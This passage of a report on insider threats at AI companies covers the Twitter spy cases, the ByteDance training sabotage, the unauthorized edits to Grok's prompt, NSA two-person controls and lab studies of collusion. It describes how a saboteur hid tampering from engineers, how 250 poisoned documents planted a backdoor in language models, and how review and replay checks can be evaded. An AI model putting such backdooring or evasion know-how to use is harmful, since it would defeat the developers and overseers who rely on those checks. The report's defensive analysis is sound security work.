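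He mostly wanted a career in return. BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter* quotes a note in which he hoped for a permanent post at Binasaker's charity, "something that secures my future and my family's". He later got a job there. Ding, the Google engineer, also wanted a better position in his home country. A check for debts or a criminal record would not reveal either motive.

### How Twitter found out, and how he left

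Twitter logged every use of Profile Viewer, but the warning came from Western intelligence officials at the end of 2015, according to Newton (2018), summarising a New York Times investigation. An alert on the number of accounts each employee opened should have caught Alzabarah months earlier, because he went from opening none in almost three months to an average of 190 a day in June. Such an alert would not have caught his look-ups of @mujtahidd, which he spread over at least nine days. Other employees had also opened that account.

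Managers confronted him on 2 December 2015, took his laptop and had him escorted out of the building. BuzzFeed News reports that he called a contact that afternoon, and that the two spent the evening phoning Binasaker and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter the next morning. He resigned by email on the way, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Prosecutors charged him almost four years later, when they could no longer arrest him.

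Twitter kept the affair quiet. A former executive told BuzzFeed News that the company's general counsel had described the departures and said, "You can never talk about it." The public learned of the affair from the Times in October 2018, nearly three years after the confrontation, and a theft of model weights could stay secret for as long.

### Ahmad Abouammo, who was not an engineer

Binasaker's first contact at Twitter was Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's relations with celebrities, media and officials in the Middle East. He also used Profile Viewer, but in his case Twitter had granted the access deliberately, so that managers like him could assess verification requests and complaints about impersonators, according to the trial judge's order in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). He opened @mujtahidd on seven days, along with an account that Binasaker had complained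 about. Binasaker gave him a watch, which Abouammo tried to sell for $42,000, and sent him $300,000 in three transfers, two of them after he had left Twitter.

Prosecutors had no direct evidence that Abouammo passed on what he saw, but the circumstantial evidence persuaded a jury. In August 2022 it convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence.

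The Supreme Court reversed part of that outcome in June 2026. One of the six counts concerned a false invoice that Abouammo created at his home in Seattle while FBI agents waited downstairs. The justices held unanimously that prosecutors should have charged that count in Seattle, not California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026), and they sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. They had agreed to hear only one of the questions he raised (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States*, 2025), so the ruling left his other five convictions in place.

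Abouammo and Alzabarah used the same tool, and looking up 6,000 people in it takes patience more than engineering skill. Their case is therefore better evidence about who had permission than about what engineers know. Abouammo did have limited technical skill, which is why Wired describes Alzabarah as the "better spy," and trial testimony confirmed that Alzabarah, the engineer, could see more data about each user. Abouammo also introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker, so the Saudi side did not have to find its second insider on its own.

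### Outsiders with staff logins

On 15 July 2020 hackers reached Twitter's internal tools without recruiting anyone. New York's financial regulator found that they had phoned employees, pretended to work in the company's IT department and talked them into giving up their login details, according to Fox Business' *Twitter hackers trick employees by posing as IT workers, NY probe finds*. Cooley, writing for New York University's compliance programme, says they persuaded four employees.

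The hackers could use the tools to take over any user's account. They took over dozens of well-known ones and posted promises to double any bitcoin that readers sent them. They collected more than $118,000, and for several hours Twitter seemed unable to stop them, according to Law Street Media's *N.Y. Department of Financial Services Releases Report On High-Profile Twitter Hack*. That sum was small compared with the harm they could have done by posting as any politician or company on the platform. A foreign government with the same access would probably have done more damage.

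The number of people with logins mattered, because callers who failed with one employee could simply ring another.

### Zatko's disclosure

After the takeover, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security specialist, to run its security. It dismissed him in January 2022, and that July he sent US authorities a long disclosure saying that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees had access to live production systems and user data.

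*Twitter Whistleblower Revelations Excerpts*, which reproduces parts of the disclosure, reports that 46 per cent of full-time staff had privileged access to production systems and data at the beginning of 2021, and 51 per cent did by the last quarter. Even if the number of staff had stayed the same, that would mean 11 per cent more people with access in under a year, and Twitter was hiring. About 30 people left each week, and Zatko's team regarded each departure as a period of higher insider risk.

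Zatko had tried to restrict this access after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, because he feared that an employee who sympathised with the rioters might tamper with the platform. According to CNN (2022), he soon learned that "it was impossible to protect the production environment". He said that all engineers could enter it and that Twitter kept no log of who went in or what they did there.

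Twitter said his claims were inaccurate and noted that it had fired him, Caplin News reported. A dismissed executive has a motive to make the company look bad. But he had been responsible for these systems, and it would be strange to invent percentages that the company could check against its own records.

Zatko's claim about missing logs appears to conflict with the records that exposed Alzabarah. Abouammo's lawyers made this point when they asked for a new trial. The judge rejected it, writing in an order reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court appendix that Zatko was describing the production environment and never mentioned the program that logged Profile Viewer. Zatko also joined Twitter five years after the look-ups. His claim and the records are consistent if Twitter logged the tool its staff used to look up accounts but not the systems underneath it. In that case, an engineer could have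 read the same data directly from a server without leaving a trace, and the logs would have missed the people with the most access.

According to the FBI complaint, Twitter limited user information after December 2015 to staff whose duties required it. If Zatko is right about 2021, the company either restricted only the tool or let permissions expand again. The second seems quite likely at a company that was hiring fast, because engineers complain right away about missing permissions but rarely mention excess ones.

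### Why the number of people matters

Stanford CIS (2022) advised Twitter to cut the number of people with root access, meaning unrestricted administrator access, to the minimum necessary. Every additional person with access gives an intelligence service one more candidate to recruit. Recruiters need only one employee with a useful tie, a grievance or an ambition they can satisfy, and such a person is more likely to exist among 5,000 people than among 50. Almutairi evidently valued that Alzabarah was the only Saudi at Twitter. If only a few support staff had been able to open Profile Viewer, the recruiters might have had nobody to approach. Abouammo was a US citizen, though, so nationality is a poor guide to who can be recruited.

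A larger group also means more logins to steal, as in 2020, and more ordinary activity for a spy to hide in. Abouammo's lawyers showed that colleagues had opened @mujtahidd too, using those innocent look-ups to make his seem ordinary. If his had been the only job that allowed this, a single look-up might have been reason enough to ask him about it.

Halving the number of people with access doesn't necessarily halve the risk. Recruiters choose their targets, so removing access from 2,500 people who would never have been approached achieves nothing if the one willing engineer keeps his. A small group is also easier to identify, and attackers can concentrate on it. But a company can realistically give 50 people physical security keys, so that a password stolen over the telephone isn't enough to log in, and have somebody read their logs. On balance small numbers seem clearly better, but the largest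 gains probably come when the group becomes small enough to watch closely.

### Records leak one at a time, weights do not

Stealing a model would be harder for an engineer with similar access than the Twitter cases suggest, because model weights are much larger than user records. An email address, a phone number and an IP address take up perhaps 100 bytes, so these details for all 6,000 users would fit in about 600 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. A one-terabyte set of weights is well over a million times as large.

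User records and model weights also differ in what a partial theft is worth. Each user record is valuable by itself, and Alzabarah allegedly began with the one that mattered most. If Twitter had stopped him the next morning, Binasaker could already have had what he wanted on @mujtahidd. An incomplete copy of a model is almost worthless, so an AI company can fail to stop most of the copying and still prevent a useful theft, provided it notices before the copy is complete.

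That advantage depends on how fast it notices. Alzabarah had 195 days between his first look-up and the confrontation. Under an egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying out a terabyte takes 100 days, so a thief with the same head start could have finished with three months to spare. If the limit applied to each account separately, a thief using four stolen accounts could finish in 25 days. A steady transfer at the maximum rate should be much easier to notice than a few look-ups, but look-ups of 190 accounts a day should have been easy to notice too.

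The size of the weights does not protect a live system from someone who wants to change it. The hackers who broke into Twitter in 2020 made their money by posting short messages through tools that could already do this. An engineer who can alter a deployed model or its instructions is in much the same position, and the change may be no longer than a tweet.

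## ByteDance and xAI: sabotage and unauthorized changes

Two AI companies have said publicly that insiders altered their systems without permission. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with other people's training jobs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, admitted twice in 2025 that someone had changed its Grok chatbot's instructions without approval. Neither case required stealing anything, so controls that stop data leaving a company would have made little difference.

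### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu joined ByteDance in 2021 as a research intern. He worked in the commercialisation technology team, which handles advertising technology, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. His case is only indirect evidence about infrastructure engineers, but it is relevant because his team shared its machines and much of its code, and the people who maintain such machines can usually alter at least as much as he could.

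In October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a research project. It said the interference had not affected its online services or commercial projects. The claim that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars was exaggerated, the company said (TechNode, 2024). Futurism describes other rumours that the intern had stolen thousands of GPUs and gone to jail.

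Tian gave his account on a podcast in October 2026, and former colleagues published a long rebuttal almost immediately. The two accounts differ from each other and from the notice ByteDance sent staff in November 2024.

| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to 30 July 2024 |
| Target | A team's research project | One other intern's jobs | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
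| Conduct | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Stopped or froze jobs about five times | Tampered with training so that the faults looked random |

Tian's account of ten days is hard to reconcile with the company's account of two months. Only the former colleagues say that the trouble began in March. Three of them made the claim under their own names, and 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. The former colleagues are also the people whose work suffered. Tian had not answered their technical claims by mid-October, and no public court document settles them.

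The motive is in dispute too. ByteDance said Tian was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. He says he had enough GPUs and acted because another intern kept shutting down colleagues' jobs and the team's leader did nothing. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) objects to his account, arguing that LlamaGen used fewer than a hundred GPUs when nobody was monopolising them, and that freezing a job leaves its GPUs idle without releasing them for anyone else.

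字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports that Tian also said the other intern had administrator rights and so could stop jobs more openly. If he is right, at least two interns on the team could halt other people's training, and the team had given one of them permission to do so.

### How the fault stayed hidden

The following chronology comes from Z Finance's summary of the former colleagues' report. In mid-March 2024 LlamaGen, a small image-generation project, began producing blotches and noise. Its lead researcher spent weeks adjusting his settings and checking the storage system. Training recovered when he stopped using the team's shared files and downloaded a clean copy of a language model the project depended on. He attributed the problem to faulty storage.

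Goku, a much larger video-generation project, started in April and ran on about a hundred machines. Its training broke down every two or three days at first, and later every two or three hours. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked shifts around the clock, with handover meetings every morning and evening. When they took a malfunctioning machine out of the cluster to test it, it would pass.

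Nobody suspected a person for months, which is less surprising than it sounds, because large training runs break down all the time. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Goku's hundred machines would have held about 800 GPUs if each had the usual eight. At Meta's rate, they would have suffered

$$\frac{419}{54} \times \frac{800}{16{,}384} \approx 0.38$$

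interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 days. The early breakdowns were therefore about as frequent as ordinary hardware faults would have been. Only the later rate, roughly 25 times higher, was clearly abnormal, and even that could have come from a bad network switch or a software bug.

Tian allegedly attended the daily meetings and belonged to the group chat where engineers discussed what to test next. A saboteur with that information could avoid each test. The team had no reason to exclude him while it was looking for a hardware fault. But a company that cannot explain a fault after several weeks could reasonably ask a few people outside the team to quietly look for tampering.

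On 30 July an engineer examining one troublesome machine found unauthorized changes to its copy of PyTorch, the standard software for training models. The machine's login records showed that only Tian had used it apart from its owners. As with the decisive log at Google, these records existed before anyone thought to read them. Colleagues say they found more code for disrupting training in Tian's personal directory on 31 July. The fault had gone unexplained for about four and a half months if counted from mid-March, or about two months if counted from the beginning of June, the starting point in ByteDance's notice.

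### The lawsuit

ByteDance at first left it to Tian's university to deal with him. It sued because he kept denying responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about rumours, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). In November 2024 a Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it was unusual to sue an intern and to seek so much money.

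The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the larger damages claim and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg saw a ruling that also ordered Tian to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan was the sum of three years' wages and some legal costs, so the two penalties may be the same money. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

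By then Tian had won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and raised nearly $30 million for a start-up valued at $200 million. 杨 (2026) reported in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* that Tian said the attention from the case was good for the business. This outcome would do little to deter a talented engineer who was considering sabotage.

### Grok's unapproved instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is text that the company adds to every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model and affects every user immediately.

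In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company removed the line.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. These off-topic replies exposed the change. An instruction that slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa could have stayed in place much longer.

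xAI said the next day that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's policies. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," said the statement, which VentureBeat reprints. xAI did not explain how the person got around the review, or say who it was. There are two obvious possibilities, and they call for different remedies. If the review was only a custom, an employee could simply have skipped it, and software that refuses unapproved changes would fix that. If someone with authority over the system overrode the review, the company would also have to restrict who can override it.

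Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI promised additional checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. The company also began publishing Grok's prompts and said a team would monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts is an easy and useful check, but it helps only if the live system uses the published text, and readers cannot inspect the model's weights in the same way. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized modification in February, so the company had had three months to make review compulsory.

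Grok caused another scandal in July 2025, when it praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to a code update that had been live for 16 hours, and did not call the update unauthorized. Mandatory approval prevents one employee from acting alone, but a company can still approve a bad change.

### Stopping a run, spoiling it, or hiding something in the model

Stopping a run is the easiest form of sabotage to notice, though, as the Goku engineers found, the cause can be much harder to identify. Engineers restart from the last checkpoint and lose whatever the machines did after it. If they save a checkpoint every $c$ hours, need $r$ hours to restart and suffer an interruption every $T$ hours, they lose about

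$$\frac{c/2 + r}{T}$$

of their computing time. With hourly checkpoints and half-hour restarts, an interruption every 60 hours wastes less than 2 per cent. An interruption every two and a half hours wastes 40 per cent.

Deleting files does more lasting damage. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer surnamed Wang whose department had moved to a new cluster. The company told the staff they could no longer use the old one, and they all acknowledged this, but Wang's old password still worked. On 3 September 2024 he logged in, entered a command to delete another department's folder and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer. It affected about 89 terabytes of models and training data and halted the department's projects.

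Wang received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and lost his appeal in June 2026. He was an algorithm engineer, a job that usually involves building models, but any employee whose old access had been left in place could have done the same. Withdrawing his old permissions would have stopped him, as would requiring a second person to approve the permanent deletion of a shared folder.

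Degrading a training run is harder to detect than crashing it, because the run continues and produces a worse model, and the company has no undamaged version to compare it with. Most new research ideas disappoint, so researchers tend to look first for their own mistakes, as LlamaGen's lead researcher allegedly did for weeks. His model's images were visibly ruined. If the tampering had made the model only slightly worse, he might have concluded that his idea was mediocre and dropped it. A competitor who wants to slow a company down could gain more from degrading a run than from crashing it.

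Planting a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, is the hardest form of sabotage to detect. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does something its developer did not intend. Ordinary tests will not reveal the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. The model also scores as well as it should, so its developers see no fault to investigate.

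### The 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which made backdooring a large model seem to require a great deal of access. The paper was written by Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions.

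The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They matched the amount of training text to each model's size, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into this text. They repeated each set-up with different random starting points and varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, for a total of 72 models. They then checked whether each finished model produced gibberish when given the trigger and wrote normally without it.

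One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably backdoor the models, but 250 did at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model.

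Reading samples of the data would be a hopeless way to find so few documents. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model's training text came to 260 million documents of about a thousand words or word fragments each. To have an even chance of seeing just one of the 250, a reviewer would have to read about

$$0.69 \times \frac{260{,}000{,}000}{250} \approx 720{,}000$$

documents picked at random. Automatic filters could do better, particularly against gibberish, but a more careful attacker would write documents that look ordinary.

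The study does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model act against its users. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, chosen partly because it is harmless and easy to measure. Teaching a model to write subtly insecure code for one customer, for example, would probably take more examples and might not work at all. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than leading commercial models, and later safety training may weaken whatever an attacker planted.

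The study is more worrying for insider risk than for outside attacks, though. An outsider has to publish documents on the web and hope that the developer collects them and its filters let them through. An engineer who maintains the data pipeline can add them after the filters have run. This requires write access to the right storage folder but no knowledge of how to design a model.

### Protecting against changes

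Most theft controls monitor or limit outgoing data, so they are poorly suited to stopping sabotage. The 250 documents would be incoming data and total less than two megabytes, and Wang's command was a single line. Encrypting stored weights does not help either if the training job itself loads altered code. Controls against sabotage have to verify that code, data and models are what the company thinks they are.

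Security planning may be giving insider sabotage less attention than it deserves. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what matters most. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which would be unlikely to have deterred an intern angry with a colleague. The top ten priorities also include special hardware to protect weights, but none is specifically about tracing training data or checking that a run can be repeated.

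Mandatory code review would guard against a change like the one to Grok's prompt, if the live system accepts only reviewed changes. It would not have caught the altered PyTorch files at ByteDance, because someone had changed the installed copy on a machine rather than the code that colleagues review.

Signed builds fill that gap. A build is the software package that a company installs on its machines. The company computes a hash of the package, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the package changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before starting a job, each machine recomputes the hash and runs the software only if the result matches the signed hash. If ByteDance's cluster had done this, the altered machine would probably have failed the check at its next restart, and Goku was restarting constantly. The check shows only that somebody approved this version of the software,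 not that it is harmless. An administrator who can switch off the check or use the signing key can still defeat it, so the people who run the cluster should not also hold the key.

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and what its hash was at each step. With such a record, a developer could spot 250 documents that appeared in storage without passing through the collection system, even if they looked innocent. The developer could also spot a shared model file that no longer matched the published original. The LlamaGen researcher did a crude version of this check when he downloaded a clean copy. Provenance is much weaker against poison that was already on the public web, because the record would correctly show that the developer collected it in the normal way.

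A company can also repeat parts of a training run on separate machines and compare the results. It starts from a saved checkpoint, feeds in the same data in the same order and should arrive at the same next checkpoint. If tampering affects a fraction $f$ of the run's segments, repeating $m$ randomly chosen segments will catch it with probability $1-(1-f)^m$. When one segment in a hundred is affected, 300 repeats give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. In a run of 10,000 segments, those repeats add 3 per cent to the computing bill.

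Even a training run that nobody has tampered with may not repeat exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition matters. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Thousands of chips do not always add their results in the same order, and the small differences grow as training goes on. Engineers can force the same order every time, which slows training somewhat, or they can tolerate small differences, which could hide a careful saboteur's changes.

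Repeating a run also reproduces any fault in the approved code or recorded data. If an engineer slips 250 poisoned documents into the official dataset, every repeat will train the same backdoor into the model. Exact repetition is therefore good at exposing someone who tampers with individual machines, as Tian's former colleagues say he did, but it can't detect changes made to the approved code or recorded data.

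## The US National Security Agency: the two-person rule after Snowden

A rule that no employee can act alone might have stopped several of the insiders described so far. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, announced such a rule in 2013 after Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered its computers, copied a huge number of secret documents. The agency also promised to cut the number of its system administrators by 90 per cent. Government auditors later checked some of these reforms, so the NSA's experience is the clearest public test of tightening control over a large technical staff.

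### What an administrator could reach

Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, first for Dell and then for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. System administrators manage accounts, repair faults and move files between machines. Snowden could do this work without reading any intelligence reports, but no effective control stopped him from reading or copying them.

Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. Journalists have published only a small fraction of them. He took an average of about 5,000 documents a day over those ten months, compared with 190 a day for Alzabarah at Twitter in his busiest month. That is too fast to pick out documents one by one, so Snowden must have copied them in bulk. In this respect, his case resembles a theft of model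 weights more than Ding's page-by-page copying at Google does.

### The promises of 2013

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, promised a "two-man rule" in a television interview on 23 June 2013 and said the agency would also track what its administrators were doing and taking, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a news report that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered together. Alexander said this would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. The US Navy had already adopted two-person control of encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union.

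In August Alexander announced that the NSA would cut the number of its system administrators by 90 per cent. The World (2013) reported that the agency had about 1,000, so about 100 would remain. He planned to move data to a cloud system in which machines would do much of the administrators' work. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cut would take place over the coming years.

The two promises are in tension, because a two-person rule needs more people. A thousand administrators make 500 pairs, or one for every 30 sites, while a hundred make only 50, or one for every 300. The plan could work only if automation removed most of the hands-on work first. Deep cuts are possible, though. The security chief of Unisys, a technology company, told Route Fifty that the company had once discovered it had more than 100 Microsoft administrators and had cut the number to fewer than 15.

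### What the auditors found

In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of 40 reforms, called the "Secure-the-Net" initiatives. Congress had the inspector general check, and from January to July 2016 auditors examined the seven of the 40 that they thought mattered most for insider risk. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They read policies and logs, interviewed staff with privileged access, inspected machine rooms and tested whether login controls kept people out of systems they weren't approved to use. A heavily redacted version of the report first became public in June 2017, after a freedom-of-information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

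| Reform | Verdict | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | Tiers of access that depend on a person's tasks |
| Count administrators and withdraw unneeded privileges | Effective | A working process for reviewing and approving access |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication, requiring two separate proofs of identity | Partial | Some high-risk users still exempt |
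| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Incomplete coverage |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | No evidence of a reduction, then a steady rise |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective | No evidence of a reduction, then a steady rise |

The auditors chose the reforms and sites deliberately, so the proportion that fell short, five in seven, may not hold for the other reforms. But the seven they chose were the most relevant to preventing another leak like Snowden's.

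The NSA could not show how many privileged users it had before and after the cut it reported. Auditors asked repeatedly for both figures and for the number of people removed. Officials said they had kept the original count by hand in a spreadsheet and no longer had it. In the summer of 2013, the agency had revoked a group of users' privileges and required them to reapply by email. This gave it a baseline, which it then reported as a reduction. The number of privileged users rose continuously after people began to re-enrol.

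Much the same happened with the staff allowed to use removable media such as portable drives. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leaks. In January 2014 the agency cancelled everyone's permission and invited new requests. It then counted the number of requests as a reduction from an earlier estimate that officials admitted they could not support. The number of people with permission grew throughout the following year.

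The auditors credited the NSA with withdrawing privileges from administrators who didn't need them, but they found no overall fall in privileged users. This is easy to miss in short accounts of the audit, such as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), which says the agency "culled the number of systems administrators". The published version of the audit blacks out all the counts, so nobody outside the government can tell whether Alexander's 90 per cent cut ever happened, and the agency itself may not know.

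The NSA's chief information officer defended the reforms as "a good news story", given how quickly the agency had acted and how large its network was. He also argued that the agency could never eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed, and accepted that some of the risk had fallen. But they criticized the agency for starting without a plan to measure whether each reform worked, which led it to report some reforms as complete when they were only partly done.

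Alexander had promised to require a second person for access to key information, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to Lay Off 90% of IT System Admins* compared this to a safe that needs two sets of keys. The auditors, however, tested a reform that covered only entry to rooms. That reform would not stop an administrator from copying files over the network from a desk, even if every rack were locked.

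### Two more technicians

The FBI arrested Harold Martin on 27 August 2016, two days before the inspector general issued the audit. Pistillo and colleagues note that Martin was an IT specialist at a defence contractor, with access to highly classified information from several agencies. He had been taking secret material since the late 1990s and kept it in his home and car. Prosecutors said agents had seized about 50 terabytes of digital information, though they did not say how much was classified. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had given anything to anyone.

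Most of Martin's thefts came before the reforms, so they are weak evidence that the reforms failed. They are better evidence of how much data an insider can remove. Fifty terabytes would hold fifty copies of a one-terabyte model, and a limit on network egress would not apply to storage devices carried out of the building over many years.

Jack Teixeira's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on colleagues to notice leaks. He was a junior technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained classified computer networks at a base on Cape Cod. From about February 2022 he posted secrets in an online chat group, first as typed paragraphs and later as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

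His colleagues had noticed a good deal. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence on top-secret sites and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he had destroyed it.
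- On 25 October he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to draw on secrets he had no reason to know. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
- On 30 January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

No one approached the security officials until after the fourth incident, and even then the officials heard a much milder version of events and did not receive the written memos. The inspector general concluded that three people who understood their duty to report had deliberately failed to do so. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The arrest came 210 days after the sticky note, and a full report could have shortened the leaks by several months. The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, according to CBS News (2023).

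Teixeira also worked night shifts in a crew of three. When there was no intelligence mission, the crew mostly monitored the air conditioning and answered the phones, and some tasks left one member alone for hours. Having three people on shift does not amount to a two-person rule if they are in different rooms. The unit also did not monitor print jobs, so anyone on the shift could print secret documents in bulk.

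The other staff did affect Teixeira's behavior. He reportedly worried that someone would catch him transcribing documents at work, so he began taking them home to photograph. This displacement, like that discussed in the OpenAI case, made the leaks worse, because photographs of marked documents are more convincing and detailed than a summary.

The inspector general also criticised the unit for confusing access to a system with a need to know what was on it. Technicians needed access to the network to maintain it, but not to the intelligence it carried. The unit had even encouraged them to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Similarly, a storage engineer at an AI company can replace a failed disk without being able to read the weights on it. The company can separate permission to maintain the disks from permission to read the weights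 by encrypting the weights and giving the keys to other staff.

### When the second person is in on it

A two-person rule assumes that the second person is honest. Suppose one engineer in a thousand would knowingly help a colleague steal a model. If software assigns each request to an approver at random, a thief has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a willing accomplice. If the thief can choose among 50 colleagues, the chance that at least one of them would help is

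$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

or nearly fifty times higher. The thief still has to find that person, and anyone approached may report the conversation. But friends and teammates often share a grievance, and a foreign government can do the recruiting itself. At Twitter, Saudi Arabia's first contact introduced its second.

Collusion is common in ordinary workplace fraud. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) cites a fraud examiners' survey in which 51 per cent of cases involved more than one person, and an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG in which 62 per cent of 750 fraudsters had colluded. These figures could be this high even if second approvers worked very well, because a control that stops lone thieves leaves mostly groups among the frauds that succeed.

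Economists have tested the two-person rule in the laboratory, usually under the name "four-eyes principle". Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play ten rounds of a bribery game for money. One player could send part of an allowance to an "official", and the experimenter tripled it. An official who accepted could then return a favour, which cost the official a little, earned the briber more and did greater damage to a third party (other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders). In some groups one official decided alone, while in others two officials had to agree. If the two still disagreed after a minute of online chat, the honest choice stood.

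Lone officials completed the corrupt deal 25 per cent of the time. Pairs completed it 47 per cent of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42 per cent when they shared it. The rate could not have risen if the second official had only added an independent veto. The veto did little because people gave it up. Among pairs that initially disagreed, 53 per cent of disagreements ended in a corrupt deal when the bribe was shared, and 73 per cent when each official received all of it. Only about 12 per cent of the statements in the chats mentioned the harm to others.

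The design of the game explains part of this result. An official could take the bribe and do nothing in return, which Schickora counted as a failed deal. Pairs were less honest than lone officials, but they also granted the favour more reliably, because they were better at seeing that a briber who got it would pay again next round. The 25 per cent for lone officials therefore partly reflects people who kept the bribe without granting the favour.

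The chat seems to matter a great deal. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side, so that two bribers had to agree before a bribe went through, and did not let them communicate. This had no effect when people played once but led to fewer bribes when they played repeatedly. To test whether communication explained the difference, Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, ran a game with 177 people at the University of Passau in which two officials either could or could not chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

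Without chat, each official accepted half of the bribes, and both accepted 25 per cent of the time, as expected if they decided independently. With chat, individual acceptance rose only to 52 per cent, but both accepted 41 per cent of the time. Chat mainly made the two officials more likely to make the same choice, whether to accept or refuse. Horten's study is a student seminar paper that rewarded participants with snacks, so it deserves limited weight, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that an approver should decide on a request before discussing it with the person who made it, at least for the most sensitive actions.

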